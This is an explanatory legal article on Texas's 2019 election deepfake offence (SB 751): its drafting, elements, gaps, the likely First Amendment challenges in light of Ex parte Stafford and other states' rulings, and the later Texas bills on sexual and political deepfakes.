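# Texas's 2019 election deepfake law (SB 751) and the bills that followed it

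## How Texas wrote the law in 2019 and what it forbids

Senate Bill 751 (SB 751), a 2019 Texas law, makes it a crime to create a deceptive video of a real person and cause it to be published within 30 days of an election, with the aim of hurting a candidate or swaying the result. Texas was the first US state to create such a crime. The law added two subsections, (d) and (e), to section 255.004 of the Texas Election Code. The offence is a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious crime in Texas below a felony.

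A deepfake is a realistic video, image or recording, usually made with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The Texas statute uses its own term, "deep fake video", which covers only video, whether or not it was made with AI.

Film studios had doctored footage of real people for decades. By 2019, many more people could do it quickly and from very little source video, the lawyer Matthew Ferraro told a reporter for Route Fifty's *States Try to Stop Political Deepfake Videos*. Senator Bryan Hughes, the Republican who wrote SB 751, warned that as publicly available tools improved, it would become harder to trust anything in public discourse. His warning is in a statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019). Hughes conceded there that the state probably could not ban the technology outright under the Constitution, but argued that it could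 limit the technology narrowly around elections, where the potential threat was greatest. This passage is the sponsor's own case for the bill and cites no precedent, though Route Fifty later presented it as the Research Center's legal analysis.

### From filing to signature

Hughes filed the bill on 11 February 2019, and the Senate State Affairs Committee heard it on 1 April. The only person to testify was Bill Sargent, a former election administrator from Galveston, who spoke in favour. According to the Texas Senate's *Witness List* (2019), five others registered support without speaking, among them the legislative director of the Texas Democratic Party, and nobody registered opposition. The American Civil Liberties Union of California, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and California's newspaper publishers all opposed versions of a comparable California bill later that year, but no such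 group signed up at the Texas Senate hearing.

The committee approved the bill 9–0. Royce West, a Democrat, joined as co-author, and the full Senate passed it 31–0 on 17 April. Representative Morgan Meyer sponsored it in the House, where the Elections Committee took testimony on 6 May and approved a revised version on 17 May, according to LegiScan's *TX SB751* (2019).

The House took up that version on 22 May on its local and consent calendar, a list for bills that members expect to pass with little opposition. According to the Texas House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2019), the next bill on the list, about exhaust from diesel vehicles, came off the calendar because five members objected, but SB 751 stayed on. Representatives Middleton, Stickland and Toth had their no votes recorded at second reading, and the journal prints no debate. The House passed SB 751 later that day, 141–3,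 with two members present but not voting. The Senate accepted the House's changes 30–0 on 25 May, Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 14 June, and it took effect on 1 September.

### The amendment that removed AI

The House committee made one substantive change, to the definition of a "deep fake video". The filed wording is in the Senate committee's print and the final wording is in the enrolled bill, both titled *S.B. No. 751* (Texas Legislature, 2019).

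| Part of the definition | As filed | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | "a video" | "a video" |
| Technique | "created with artificial intelligence" | any technique |
| Intent to deceive | goes with what the video "appears to depict" | goes with the making: "created with the intent to deceive" |
| Content | "a real person performing an action that did not occur in reality" | the same words |

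The House committee's account in the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* mentions the removal of AI but gives no reason for it. Because of the change, someone can commit the offence by splicing real footage in ordinary editing software, or by filming a lookalike and passing the result off as genuine. A prosecutor need not prove which tool produced the video, but the offence now reaches well beyond the technology Hughes had described.

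The rewording also tied the phrase "intent to deceive" to the act of creating the video, so the maker must have intended to deceive while making it. In the filed text, the phrase loosely modified the video itself.

The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019) of the finished bill, dated 12 June, gives the new definition correctly. But it also reprints Hughes's original statement, which describes SB 751 as a measure against video made with AI and so misstates the scope of the final law.

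### The offence, element by element

Suppose a consultant for a challenger in a city election uses an AI tool to make a video of the mayor, who is running for re-election, taking an envelope of cash from a builder. The meeting never happened. Twelve days before the vote, the consultant posts the video as hidden-camera footage, hoping voters will believe it and vote the mayor out. This is a crime under section 255.004 of the Texas Legislature's current *Election Code*.

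The consultant must intend either to injure a candidate or to influence the result of an election, so the person in the video need not be a candidate. If the clip instead showed a county clerk shredding ballots, the consultant would still commit the offence if the aim was to influence the result. A film student who made and posted the envelope clip to show off a technique, without intending to harm the mayor or affect the vote, would not.

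The law next requires that the person both create the video and cause it to be published or distributed. A consultant who makes the clip and leaves it on a laptop has committed no offence. Neither, it appears, has a neighbour who finds the clip online and sends it to thousands of voters knowing it to be false, because the neighbour did not create it. This is a large gap, since videos go viral mostly through people who did not make them. The enacted text does not support two early accounts of this requirement. TribTalk's *Texas deepfake law unlikely to survive scrutiny of the courts* (2019) put an "or" between the two acts, which would make them separate crimes, and Route Fifty told its readers that a Texan who spread a video made elsewhere would be liable.

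The consultant still meets the second half of the offense by asking a friend to post the video, because "causes" covers that. The section itself does not settle whether a candidate who orders the clip from a freelancer and then posts it commits the offense. Ordering a video may count as creating it, and even if it doesn't, general rules on accomplices may make the candidate liable.

The 2019 offence covers only video, so it does not apply to a faked photograph or a recorded phone call that uses a cloned voice. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature would have extended it to images and audio.

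It is unclear whether a fake video of a mayor sitting at a desk and confessing to taking a bribe shows the mayor "performing an action", as the definition requires. Speaking is something a person does, and legislators plainly had fake speech in mind. Hughes's statement of intent refers to "saying and/or doing", and the House committee's analysis refers to a person appearing "to say or do something". But both documents mention speech separately from action, while the definition mentions only action. California's drafters, working in the same year, listed a candidate's "appearance, speech, or conduct", and a defendant facing jail would argue that Texas could have done the same. Including speech seems the better reading, because a law against fake videos that left out fake speech would miss much of what Hughes set out to stop. Still, a prosecutor who brought such a case would be relying on a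 purpose that the drafters left out of the text, with no printed House debate to support it.

The definition is also limited to actions that "did not occur in reality," so genuine footage with a false caption falls outside it. For example, if a mayor is filmed taking an envelope from a builder, and the envelope held a birthday card, a caption calling it a bribe doesn't bring the video under the definition, because the mayor did take the envelope.

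Suppose the consultant runs the words "AI-generated satire" across the clip from beginning to end. The statute has no exemption for labels or parody, so the label is not an automatic defence, but it is strong evidence that the consultant did not intend to deceive anyone. Without that intent, the clip is not a "deep fake video". A label that flashed by in tiny type would be much weaker evidence. The intent requirement also leaves an odd gap. If the consultant made the clip as a joke for an office party and only later decided to post it as real, the intent to deceive came after the creation, so on a literal reading the consultant has not broken the law.

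The 30-day window is the simplest element to apply and perhaps the easiest to evade. If the consultant had posted the clip 45 days before the vote, posting it would not have been an offence, however much damage it did. The window applies to the date of publication, regardless of when the clip was made. The law does not address a clip that is posted 45 days before the vote and stays online into the final month, though a prosecutor might argue that it was still being distributed. Because the law says "within 30 days of an election" without the word "before", a literal reading also covers the 30 days after polling day, although few people could intend to influence the result by then. A separate 2025 bill would have deleted the window.

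SB 751 has no penalty clause of its own. It relies on subsection (c) of the section it amended, which already made an offence under that section a Class A misdemeanor. The Texas *Penal Code* punishes a Class A misdemeanor with up to one year in jail, a fine of up to $4,000, or both. The same section contains the true source provision, subsection (b), which makes it a crime to misstate who a campaign message comes from and opens with the same words about intent as the deepfake offence. The Court of Criminal Appeals, the highest Texas court for criminal cases, held subsection (b) unconstitutional in 2024.

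### What the law leaves out

Texas enacted none of the exemptions in California's law on the same problem, Assembly Bill 730 (AB 730). As enacted in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019), that law applied for 60 days before an election to deceptive images, audio and video of candidates. It allowed anyone to distribute such material with a notice that it "has been manipulated", which for a video had to stay on screen throughout. It also exempted satire and parody and, on certain conditions, news reports. News organisations have less need of an exemption in Texas, since a station that airs someone else's fake did not create it, but a satirist's only protection there is that the law requires an intent to deceive.

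The two laws also give enforcement to different people. A California candidate could ask a court to stop the distribution of a fake, with priority over other cases, and could sue for damages, though only on clear and convincing evidence. SB 751 does not let the person in the video sue or seek a court order. The mayor in the example can only complain to the police or a prosecutor, who may or may not act. Any conviction would almost certainly come after the election, and it would not remove the clip. An amendment offered in the Texas Legislature in 2025 would have let people depicted in such material seek a court order.

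SB 751 does not require social media companies to remove, label or report anything. This was not unusual at the time, as California's AB 730 expressly left alone Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The Texas offence has no end date, whereas AB 730 was due to expire on 1 January 2023.

### Was Texas first, and did the Pelosi video prompt the law?

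The claim that Texas was first is accurate if worded carefully. Abbott signed SB 751 more than three months before Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's AB 730 on 3 October 2019. AB 730 also created no crime and offers only court orders and damages, although Route Fifty, writing before Newsom signed it, counted it among laws that "criminalize" deepfakes. *AB 730* (2019), the California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's review of the arguments that September, described the Texas offence as already in force.

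Texas was the first state to make political deepfakes a crime, though other states already had laws on related material. Virginia had extended its ban on non-consensual pornography to faked images in July 2019. California had begun restricting campaign pictures with pasted-in faces in 1998, after a candidate in Illinois put his own face into a photograph of a bill signing.

SB 751 predates the Nancy Pelosi video, the other common explanation for the law. The video, which spread on Facebook in May 2019, was altered to make Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem to slur her words as if drunk. *Political Deepfakes and Elections*, an entry in MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia, begins with this video and places the California and Texas laws soon after it. The original footage came from a conference in Washington on Wednesday 22 May (Associated Press, 2019), and a Facebook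 page called Politics WatchDog posted the altered version the same day, according to Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show House Speaker Pelosi Drunk As A Skunk* (2019). By then SB 751 was already 100 days old. The Senate had passed it five weeks earlier, and the House passed it that same day.

The Pelosi video also can't explain why the House dropped the reference to AI, because the committee had approved that change on 17 May, before the video appeared. At most, the uproar may have eased the last two steps, the Senate's concurrence and the governor's signature, but the bill had already passed the Senate 31–0 and would probably have cleared both anyway. The timing fits the video's influence much better in California, where AB 730 began in February as a bill about voter registration. An amended text from June 2019, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019), shows it becoming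 a bill on deceptive media about a month after the video appeared.

The Pelosi clip probably would not have met the Texas definition. Valverde (2019) explained in *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech* that the footage was real and had only been slowed. The bill as filed would not have covered the clip, because its maker did not use AI to invent a scene. The enacted text does not require AI, but a prosecutor would have to argue that slurring a speech is a different action from giving it.

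## Whether the law violates the First Amendment

In September 2019, the month SB 751 took effect, Jared Schroeder, a journalism professor at Southern Methodist University, predicted in TribTalk that the courts would strike it down. He sympathised with the law's aim, but the US Supreme Court reads the First Amendment as protecting a great deal of deliberate falsehood. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a federal crime to falsely claim military honours, and the lead opinion described true speech as the remedy for false speech. Schroeder thought a fake video made for political advantage would get the same protection.

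Schroeder also relied on *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), in which five justices struck down limits on campaign spending by certain groups. Texas was likewise trying to protect political debate by restricting it, which the Court has long resisted. The further objection that the law would conflict with Section 230 by making Facebook or YouTube liable for their users' videos is weak, because a platform that hosts a video did not create it.

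The law's defenders can draw on the same precedents. *Alvarez* left in place long-standing exceptions such as fraud and defamation, and the Supreme Court accepts that states have a compelling interest in honest elections. A fabricated video of a mayor taking cash is a false statement of fact, and its maker wants voters to act on it. Lawyers at Troutman Amin predicted in *Texas Did It First* (National Law Review, 2024) that the offence would survive because it targets one well-defined kind of deception and the words "intent to deceive" exclude parody. They described it as a ban on fabricated depictions of candidates, but the law is broader, because the video can show any real person.

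### *Ex parte Stafford*

No Texas court has ruled on the 2019 offence. The closest case is *Ex parte Stafford*, which concerned the true source provision, two subsections above the one that created the offence.

Prosecutors in Collin County accused John Morgan Stafford, a Democratic activist who had once run for Plano City Council, of sending text messages on 15 and 16 April 2021 that appeared to come from a Republican or conservative campaign. The texts identified the Republicans in officially nonpartisan local races, and the charge named six candidates. The alleged lie was about who had sent the texts, and neither appeals court suggested that the party labels were wrong.

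Stafford applied for a pretrial writ of habeas corpus, which in Texas allows a defendant to bring a facial challenge, a claim that the law is invalid as written, whatever the defendant did. The trial judge denied the application. On 1 May 2023 the state appeals court in Dallas reversed that decision and ordered the charge dismissed.

Courts normally presume that a law is valid, but they presume that a law punishing speech for its content is invalid. They apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. In *Ex parte Stafford* (2023), Justice Dennise Garcia accepted that preventing election fraud was a compelling interest but found that the provision reached far beyond it. The provision prohibited "representing" that a communication came from a source other than the true one, while a neighbouring section,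 255.005, prohibited *mis*representing one's identity. On Garcia's reading, an intern who posted a candidate's views with permission could face charges, as could a volunteer whose texting software hid their phone number. Texas cited only common sense as evidence that it needed the provision in addition to section 255.005.

The state asked the Court of Criminal Appeals to review the decision. According to the summary in the Texas State Prosecuting Attorney's *Stafford, John Morgan, Ex Parte* (2023), the state argued that the Dallas judges had misread the provision, which it said only prohibited naming a false source and did not require anyone to name a source.

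In *Ex Parte Stafford* (2024), the Court of Criminal Appeals ruled for Stafford on 4 September. Judge Jesse McClure wrote for a six-judge majority that included Judges Hervey, Richardson, Newell, Walker and Slaughter. Presiding Judge Sharon Keller wrote a concurrence, which Richardson, Newell and Slaughter joined. Judge Keel concurred without an opinion, and Judge Kevin Yeary was the only dissenter.

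The majority agreed that Texas had a compelling interest in stopping dishonest conduct that harms elections, so the case depended on how narrowly the legislature had drafted the provision. The provision required intent "to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". McClure reasoned that this phrase excluded almost nothing, because influencing elections is the essence of political speech. Even a reminder to vote in Saturday's primary would meet the requirement. The code defined a "campaign communication" as anything written or spoken that related to a campaign, and it did not define "true source". Citizens therefore had to depend on the "sense of humor, kindness, or leniency of prosecutors".

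McClure also objected that the provision did not require prosecutors to show that a misstatement about the source was material, meaning important enough to affect anyone's judgment. The majority read the provision as criminalizing accurate messages sent unsigned, although the Supreme Court had struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Section 255.005 already gave Texas a narrower way to punish impostors.

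The majority was more sympathetic than the Dallas court to the state's concerns about counter-speech (public rebuttal), which matter for deepfakes. Garcia had seen nothing to suggest that counter-speech would fail. Texas replied that a correction may not undo the damage in the short time a campaign allows, and McClure conceded that counter-speech might not be an adequate alternative.

Keller, in *Ex Parte Stafford* (2024), concentrated on pen names and parody. Hamilton, Madison and Jay signed the Federalist Papers "Publius", after a Roman aristocrat, while trying to influence the vote on the US Constitution. She wrote that they had named a source other than the true one under the Texas provision, as had parody accounts and satirical news sites that invent quotes from politicians. Keller thought that a definition of "represents" closer to "assert as fact" might have avoided the problem, but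 she would not supply one herself because people who read the statute would still see the broad wording and might keep quiet.

Yeary, in *Ex Parte Stafford* (2024), accused the majority of choosing a reading that guaranteed the provision would be struck down, when judges have a duty to prefer a reasonable reading that saves a law. In his view, someone who names no source has not represented a false one, an obviously fictitious pen name is not "a source", and a parodist lacks the intent to defraud. He also thought the majority should have first considered whether lying about who is speaking is fraud, which the First Amendment may not protect at all. If it is unprotected, strict scrutiny does not apply. Yeary seems right about unsigned leaflets, which make no claim about their source. Pen names are harder, since "Publius" does refer to someone, and the provision did not distinguish real sources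 from invented ones.

In its commentary on the ruling, *Ex Parte Stafford* (2024), the Texas District and County Attorneys Association said that legislators find it very difficult to restrict political speech without violating the First Amendment. It suggested that the legislature might try to narrow the provision.

### How far the reasoning reaches the 2019 offence

The court struck down only subsection (b), so the deepfake offence in subsections (d) and (e) remained law. The table compares the judges' main objections to the true source provision with the wording of the deepfake offence.

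| Complaint about the true source provision | The 2019 offence |
|---|---|
| Intent "to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election" excludes almost nothing | Same words |
| No materiality requirement | None either |
| Reaches truthful messages | The action shown must not have occurred |
| Reaches anonymous speech and pen names | The speaker's identity is irrelevant |
| No exception for reposts | Only someone who created the video can commit the offence |
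| Reaches parody | No exemption, but the maker must intend to deceive |
| Key term undefined | "Deep fake video" has a definition, though the word "action" is unclear |

The offence's worst weakness is probably that it has no materiality requirement. Suppose a candidate misses a free throw at a charity basketball game, and two weeks before the vote the candidate's own media consultant edits the footage so that the ball goes in, then posts it. Read literally, the statute makes this a crime, because the clip shows a real person doing something that did not happen and the consultant wants viewers to believe it and hopes it will win votes. It would be a crime even though the candidate approved the clip and no sensible voter would care. A defendant could use such examples to argue that Texas did not choose the least restrictive means, because it could have limited the offence to fakes that matter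 to a voter's decision.

The offence is much easier to defend on parody, because its "intent to deceive" requirement gives much of the protection that Keller, joined by three other judges, sought through a narrower definition of "represents". But that protection is imperfect, because good parody often looks real at first glance and a prosecutor has to guess what the maker intended. Garcia similarly gave little weight to the intent requirements in the true source provision, because a charge does damage before a trial can settle what the speaker meant.

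A court would probably not treat everything the 2019 offence covers as fraud, although Yeary's argument about fraud might seem to suit deepfakes even better than misattributed texts. The legal dictionary definition he quoted covers the misrepresentation of a *material* fact that leads someone to act to their own detriment, and the offence requires neither materiality nor detriment. If the court did not treat it all as fraud, Texas would have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

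Texas would have a better answer on that point than it had in *Stafford*. Section 255.005 applies to people who lie about who they are, so a consultant who posts a fake bribery video under their own name does not violate it. Libel law would cover that video, but a judgment would almost certainly come long after the election. The 30-day window also helps Texas because it limits the crime to the period when a rebuttal is least likely to reach voters in time, which is the problem McClure acknowledged.

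The offence is therefore much easier to defend than the provision the court struck down, although a judge who gave weight to materiality could still find it too broad. Commentary on *Stafford* is consistent with either result. The Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024) concludes that states may not broadly ban "misleading" political speech, but may sometimes restrict narrow categories of fraudulent and malicious speech.

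### Federal rulings on other states' laws

Federal judges have dealt with newer election deepfake laws directly, and where they have reached the First Amendment question the states have mostly lost.

California's case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts political comedy as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI-generated voice like Kamala Harris's called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying it was one. Governor Gavin Newsom said that such manipulation should be illegal. On 17 September 2024 he signed Assembly Bill 2839 (AB 2839), which allowed any recipient of "materially deceptive" election content to sue over it, and Assembly Bill 2655 (AB 2655), which required large platforms to deal with such content. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a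 running case page by Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

On 2 October 2024 Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked most of California's AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" in an order that Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California's Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional* quotes at length. He struck the law down on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*, though he accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. The state could point to examples such as the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that imitated President Biden and told people not to vote. Texas had no such example when it passed SB 751 in 2019, but its lawyers could now cite many.

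California lost because it had not tried less restrictive means. Mendez listed several, such as limiting the law to falsehoods about when and where to vote, or to speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting. He also thought that fact-checking and crowdsourced notes on social media could address much of the problem. He rejected the comparison with fraud because fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie or was injured, and under *Alvarez* an intent to deceive is not enough by itself. That reasoning would weaken Texas's case, because its law relies heavily on intent and does not require anyone to be fooled.

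Other parts of the ruling would not apply to the Texas law. AB 2839 punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, which Mendez called viewpoint discrimination. The Texas offence covers both, as the free-throw clip shows. AB 2839 also had easier rules for broadcasters and for candidates posting about themselves, and it allowed almost anyone to sue. Texas has one rule for everybody and leaves enforcement to prosecutors, although its penalty is jail instead of damages. Texas also requires no label, whereas California required satirists to add one so large that it could fill the screen, which Mendez wrote "would kill the joke".

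AB 2655 is less relevant here because SB 751 places no duties on platforms. Mendez struck down AB 2655 on 5 August 2025 (Spoto, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers say he did so because it conflicted with Section 230. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025, and the plaintiffs filed their answer in March 2026. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists no appeals court decision since then.

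Minnesota's law resembles the Texas offence more closely, since it is a criminal statute and uses nearly the same phrase about injuring a candidate or influencing an election. But it is broader in that it covers images and audio as well as video, applies for 90 days before an election, and punishes people who merely share a deepfake if they knew, or should have known, what it was. It does not require an intent to deceive, though the fake must be realistic enough to convince a reasonable person. A decision upholding Minnesota's law would therefore help Texas a good deal, and if the law were struck down, Texas could still argue that its own is narrower.

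No court has yet decided whether Minnesota's law is constitutional. Kohls challenged it with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote for the Eighth Circuit on 9 February 2026 that Kohls had no standing, meaning no legal right to bring the case, because his labelled parodies were not deepfakes under the statute. Franson had standing, but she had waited more than sixteen months to ask for an emergency order against a law she had voted for, and the court refused her one without ruling on the First Amendment. The appeals court later declined to rehear the case, and the trial court is holding it for possible coordination with a similar suit by Musk's company X Corp., according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

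X has also struggled to get a ruling on Minnesota's deepfake law. In December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino rejected its early request for judgment because it had not shown standing, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025). MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported that she dismissed X's Section 230 claim and left its First Amendment claim undecided. X then amended its complaint. In September 2026, the state's attorney general asked her to dismiss the amended complaint, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

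The same month, a political action committee in Montana got further with its challenge because someone had already accused it of breaking that state's new election deepfake law. *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* (Hansen) reports that US District Judge Susan Watters ruled in the committee's favour on First Amendment grounds. None of these decisions binds a Texas court, but a defendant there would cite the California and Montana rulings.

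### Why no court has ruled on the Texas offence

Nobody appears to have challenged the 2019 offence in court. The Minnesota litigation suggests why a challenge would be hard to bring. Someone who sues before any prosecution must show that they intend to do something the law arguably forbids and that they face a credible threat of prosecution for it. If prosecutors have never used the law, the state can argue that there is no such threat.

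The wording of the Texas offence also makes it hard to find a suitable plaintiff. A satirist who labels every video would probably fail as Kohls did. A person in Franson's position would fail too, because Texas does not punish people who only share a video. The plaintiff whom the law most clearly covers would have to tell a federal judge that they planned to deceive voters in the last month of a campaign, and few people would be willing to do that. The most promising plaintiff may be a comedian who makes realistic fakes without labels and fears that a prosecutor would mistake the joke for deception.

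A person facing charges would not have this problem and could challenge the law before trial, as Stafford did. The first serious prosecution would therefore probably lead to the first serious constitutional challenge, which gives a cautious prosecutor a reason not to charge the offence. According to Yeary, the true source wording had been in Texas law since 1975. Garcia found only one earlier reported case of an indictment under the provision, and nobody in that case had questioned whether it was constitutional.

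## Later Texas bills on sexual and political deepfakes

Texas legislators could have repaired the 2019 election offence without waiting for a court, but they have not changed it. Bills to update it came up in 2025, and none became law. Legislators have done far more about sexual deepfakes. In 2023 they used SB 751's definition of a "deep fake video" in a new sexual offence, and in 2025 they removed most of it from that offence.

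### The borrowed definition

Senator Joan Huffman's SB 1361 created section 21.165 of the Penal Code. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1361* (2023) makes it a Class A misdemeanor to knowingly produce or electronically distribute, without a person's effective consent, a deep fake video that appears to show that person with intimate parts exposed or engaged in sexual conduct. Nobody in either chamber voted against the bill, and Governor Abbott signed it on 2 June 2023, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1361* (2023).

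The definition matches SB 751's word for word. Huffman's statement of intent, in the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, is about artificial intelligence and computer software. The definition mentions neither, because the House had removed AI from SB 751's definition in 2019.

The rest of the offence is much broader than the election crime. It punishes people who produce or distribute a fake, so unlike under the election law, someone can face charges for knowingly passing on a deepfake that a stranger made. It has no 30-day window, and prosecutors need not prove that the defendant meant to harm the person in the video.

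The borrowed definition fit sexual deepfakes poorly. It covered only video, so it did not apply to a man who used an app to turn a colleague's holiday photograph into a nude picture. It also required an intent to deceive, which suits election deepfakes because they do harm by fooling people. Sexual deepfakes can humiliate the women in them even when every viewer knows they are fake, yet a website selling videos that it openly advertised as fake could argue that it deceived nobody.

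A separate law, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2700* (2023), extended three existing offences on sexual images of children to material made with AI, if the child is recognisable as an actual person and the maker used a real image of that child. It did not cover children invented entirely by software. Consent is irrelevant to these offences. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023) lists the law as effective from 1 September 2023.

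### The 2025 rewrite

SB 441 replaced the borrowed definition. It became law on 20 June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *TX SB441* (2025), and took effect that September. The table compares the election offence with both versions of section 21.165, using the wording in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 441*.

| | Election offence, since 2019 | Section 21.165, 2023 | Section 21.165, since September 2025 |
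|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Video | Video | Photographs, film, video and other visual recordings |
| Deception | Maker must intend to deceive | Maker must intend to deceive | A reasonable person could not tell it from a genuine image |
| Act | Create and cause to be published | Produce or distribute | Produce or distribute |
| Consent | Irrelevant | Effective consent | Signed agreement in plain language |
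| Label saying it is fake | Evidence of no intent to deceive | Evidence of no intent to deceive | No defence |
| Penalty | Class A misdemeanor | Class A misdemeanor | Class A misdemeanor; third-degree felony for a repeat offender or a victim under 18 |

The most important change is the removal of the intent requirement. The website selling openly fake videos can no longer use that openness as a defence, because the offence now depends on how the image looks. Consent requires a signed agreement that describes the fake and, if the fake will form part of a longer work, identifies that work. A court must order anyone it convicts to compensate the victim.

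SB 441 also made it a crime to threaten to produce or distribute "deep fake media" in order to coerce, extort, harass or intimidate someone. The offense is normally a Class B misdemeanor, one grade below Class A. Neither the clause nor the definition of "deep fake media" requires the threatened fake to be sexual. Read literally, the clause would cover a consultant who threatens a mayor with a fake bribery video 45 days before an election, even though publishing the video that day would not violate SB 751. A court might limit the clause to sexual material because the section's heading refers to "sexually explicit media".

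The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 449* (2025) contained the same new definition but not the threat offence or the written consent rule. Both chambers passed it, but SB 441 made it largely redundant. Two other bills, HB 2551 and SB 1108, proposed the same change from video to all visual material, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank.

### Websites and toolmakers

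Unlike SB 751, SB 441 places duties on technology companies. A website or app, including a social media platform, must give people an easy way to request the removal of an intimate fake. If the site leaves the material up for more than 72 hours after the person depicted asks for its removal, that person can sue for damages. The site must also make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The attorney general can seek a court order against a company that repeatedly breaks these rules.

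People depicted without their consent can also sue the owner of a "nudification" app, one designed and marketed mainly for making such images, if the owner knew or recklessly disregarded that they had not consented. A payment processor that recklessly handles the money faces the same liability. Victims generally have ten years to sue after discovering the material, and they may use a pseudonym. A platform sued under the 72-hour rule would probably invoke Section 230, the federal liability shield for online services.

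SB 441 gives makers of general AI tools an affirmative defence to the criminal charge, which the defendant has to prove. A developer must show that its terms of use prohibited sexual deepfakes and that it took active steps to prevent them, such as filtering the tool's output.

Other 2025 measures went further on children. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 20* (2025) makes it a felony to possess or promote obscene material that appears to show a child, whether the image is a photograph, a cartoon or AI-generated. It covers images of invented children, which HB 2700 left out, but only if the material is legally obscene. SB 20 also punishes anyone who uses a real child's image to train an AI model with the intent of producing child pornography. The lowest grade is a state jail felony, and previous convictions raise it. Neither chamber recorded a vote against the bill. The Legislature also passed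 SB 1621, which rewrote the definition of a depiction of a child.

HB 581 regulates tools that let the public create sexual material harmful to minors. Operators must check users' ages, and according to the Texas Legislature's committee analysis, anyone whose image is used in the material must be a consenting adult. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 581* (2025) sets penalties of up to $10,000 for each day of violation, plus up to $250,000 if a minor gains access to the material.

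HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Plural Policy's *HB 149* (2025)). A House amendment in the Texas Legislature's records prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of making child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes that violate section 21.165. The word "sole" greatly limits this clause, because a company that sells a general image generator could know that some customers make nude fakes with it and still have other purposes in selling it.

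The Act does little about election deepfakes. According to the Austin Chronicle, its penalties apply to developers and deployers of AI systems, not to end users such as a campaign that makes its own deepfake advertisement. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. *Texas 89th Legislature* (Gollwitzer, 2025) summarizes two more laws from the same session, on social media takedowns (HB 3133) and "catfishing" (HB 783).

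### The Phelan mailer

Faked pictures in a political mailer, which the election offence did not cover, prompted the push to update it. In 2024 Dade Phelan, the Republican Speaker of the Texas House, was fighting a primary challenge from David Covey. Club for Growth Action, a conservative political action committee, sent voters a mailer showing Phelan in an intimate hug with Nancy Pelosi. The picture appeared to be a reworking of a real one of Pelosi hugging Hakeem Jeffries, her successor as House Democratic leader. A second fake, on the other side of the mailer, put Phelan at the lectern of a Texas House Democratic Caucus news conference.

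The Texas Tribune noted that SB 751 did not apply to the mailer, both because it contained photographs and because it went out just before the 30-day window opened.

Andrew Cates, a political lawyer, raised the mailer a few days later before the House's select committee on AI. Cates said "It's not against the law here" and suggested extending SB 751 to radio, sound, speech and text. Cates also wanted to make the offence a third-degree felony, because political groups fear felonies and may not know about misdemeanors. The committee's chair, Giovanni Capriglione, suggested that a video was just "multiple images played really quickly". That argument would fail in a prosecution over two photographs, but Capriglione also said that the legislature might need to change the law.

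### The 2025 election bills

Legislators filed several bills for the 2025 session. The mailer is a useful test of these bills because, to cover it, a bill had to address both its medium and its date. The table assumes that the sender meant to deceive voters.

| Bill | Media covered | 30-day window | Would it have covered the mailer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 401 | Video | Removed | No, because the fakes were photographs |
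| HB 556 | Images, audio, video, radio and text | Kept | No, because it went out too early |
| HB 2795 | Video, and altered images as a lesser offence | Removed | Yes, unless labelled or recognisable as satire |
| SB 893 | Video and audio, and altered images as a lesser offence | Removed | Yes, unless labelled or recognisable as satire |
| HB 366 | Images, audio and video in political advertising | None | Yes, but a disclosure would have made it lawful |

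Representative González of El Paso wrote the first two bills, and each dealt with only one of the two problems. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 401* (2024) only deleted the window. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 556* (2024) widened the media but also dropped the requirement that the fake show a real person doing something that did not happen. It would have covered any image, recording or text "created or modified" with AI or other software with intent to deceive. A misleading leaflet typed in a word processor would have qualified if its author published it in the last month of a campaign to influence the result. The bill was close to a general ban on deceptive campaigning, and it would have fared worse under *Stafford* than the 2019 offence would.

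Representative James Talarico's *H.B. No. 2795* (2025) was more carefully drafted. It removed the window and added a Class B misdemeanor for altered images, with exceptions for obvious satire and superficial changes such as adjusted brightness. A clear label on the image was a defence.

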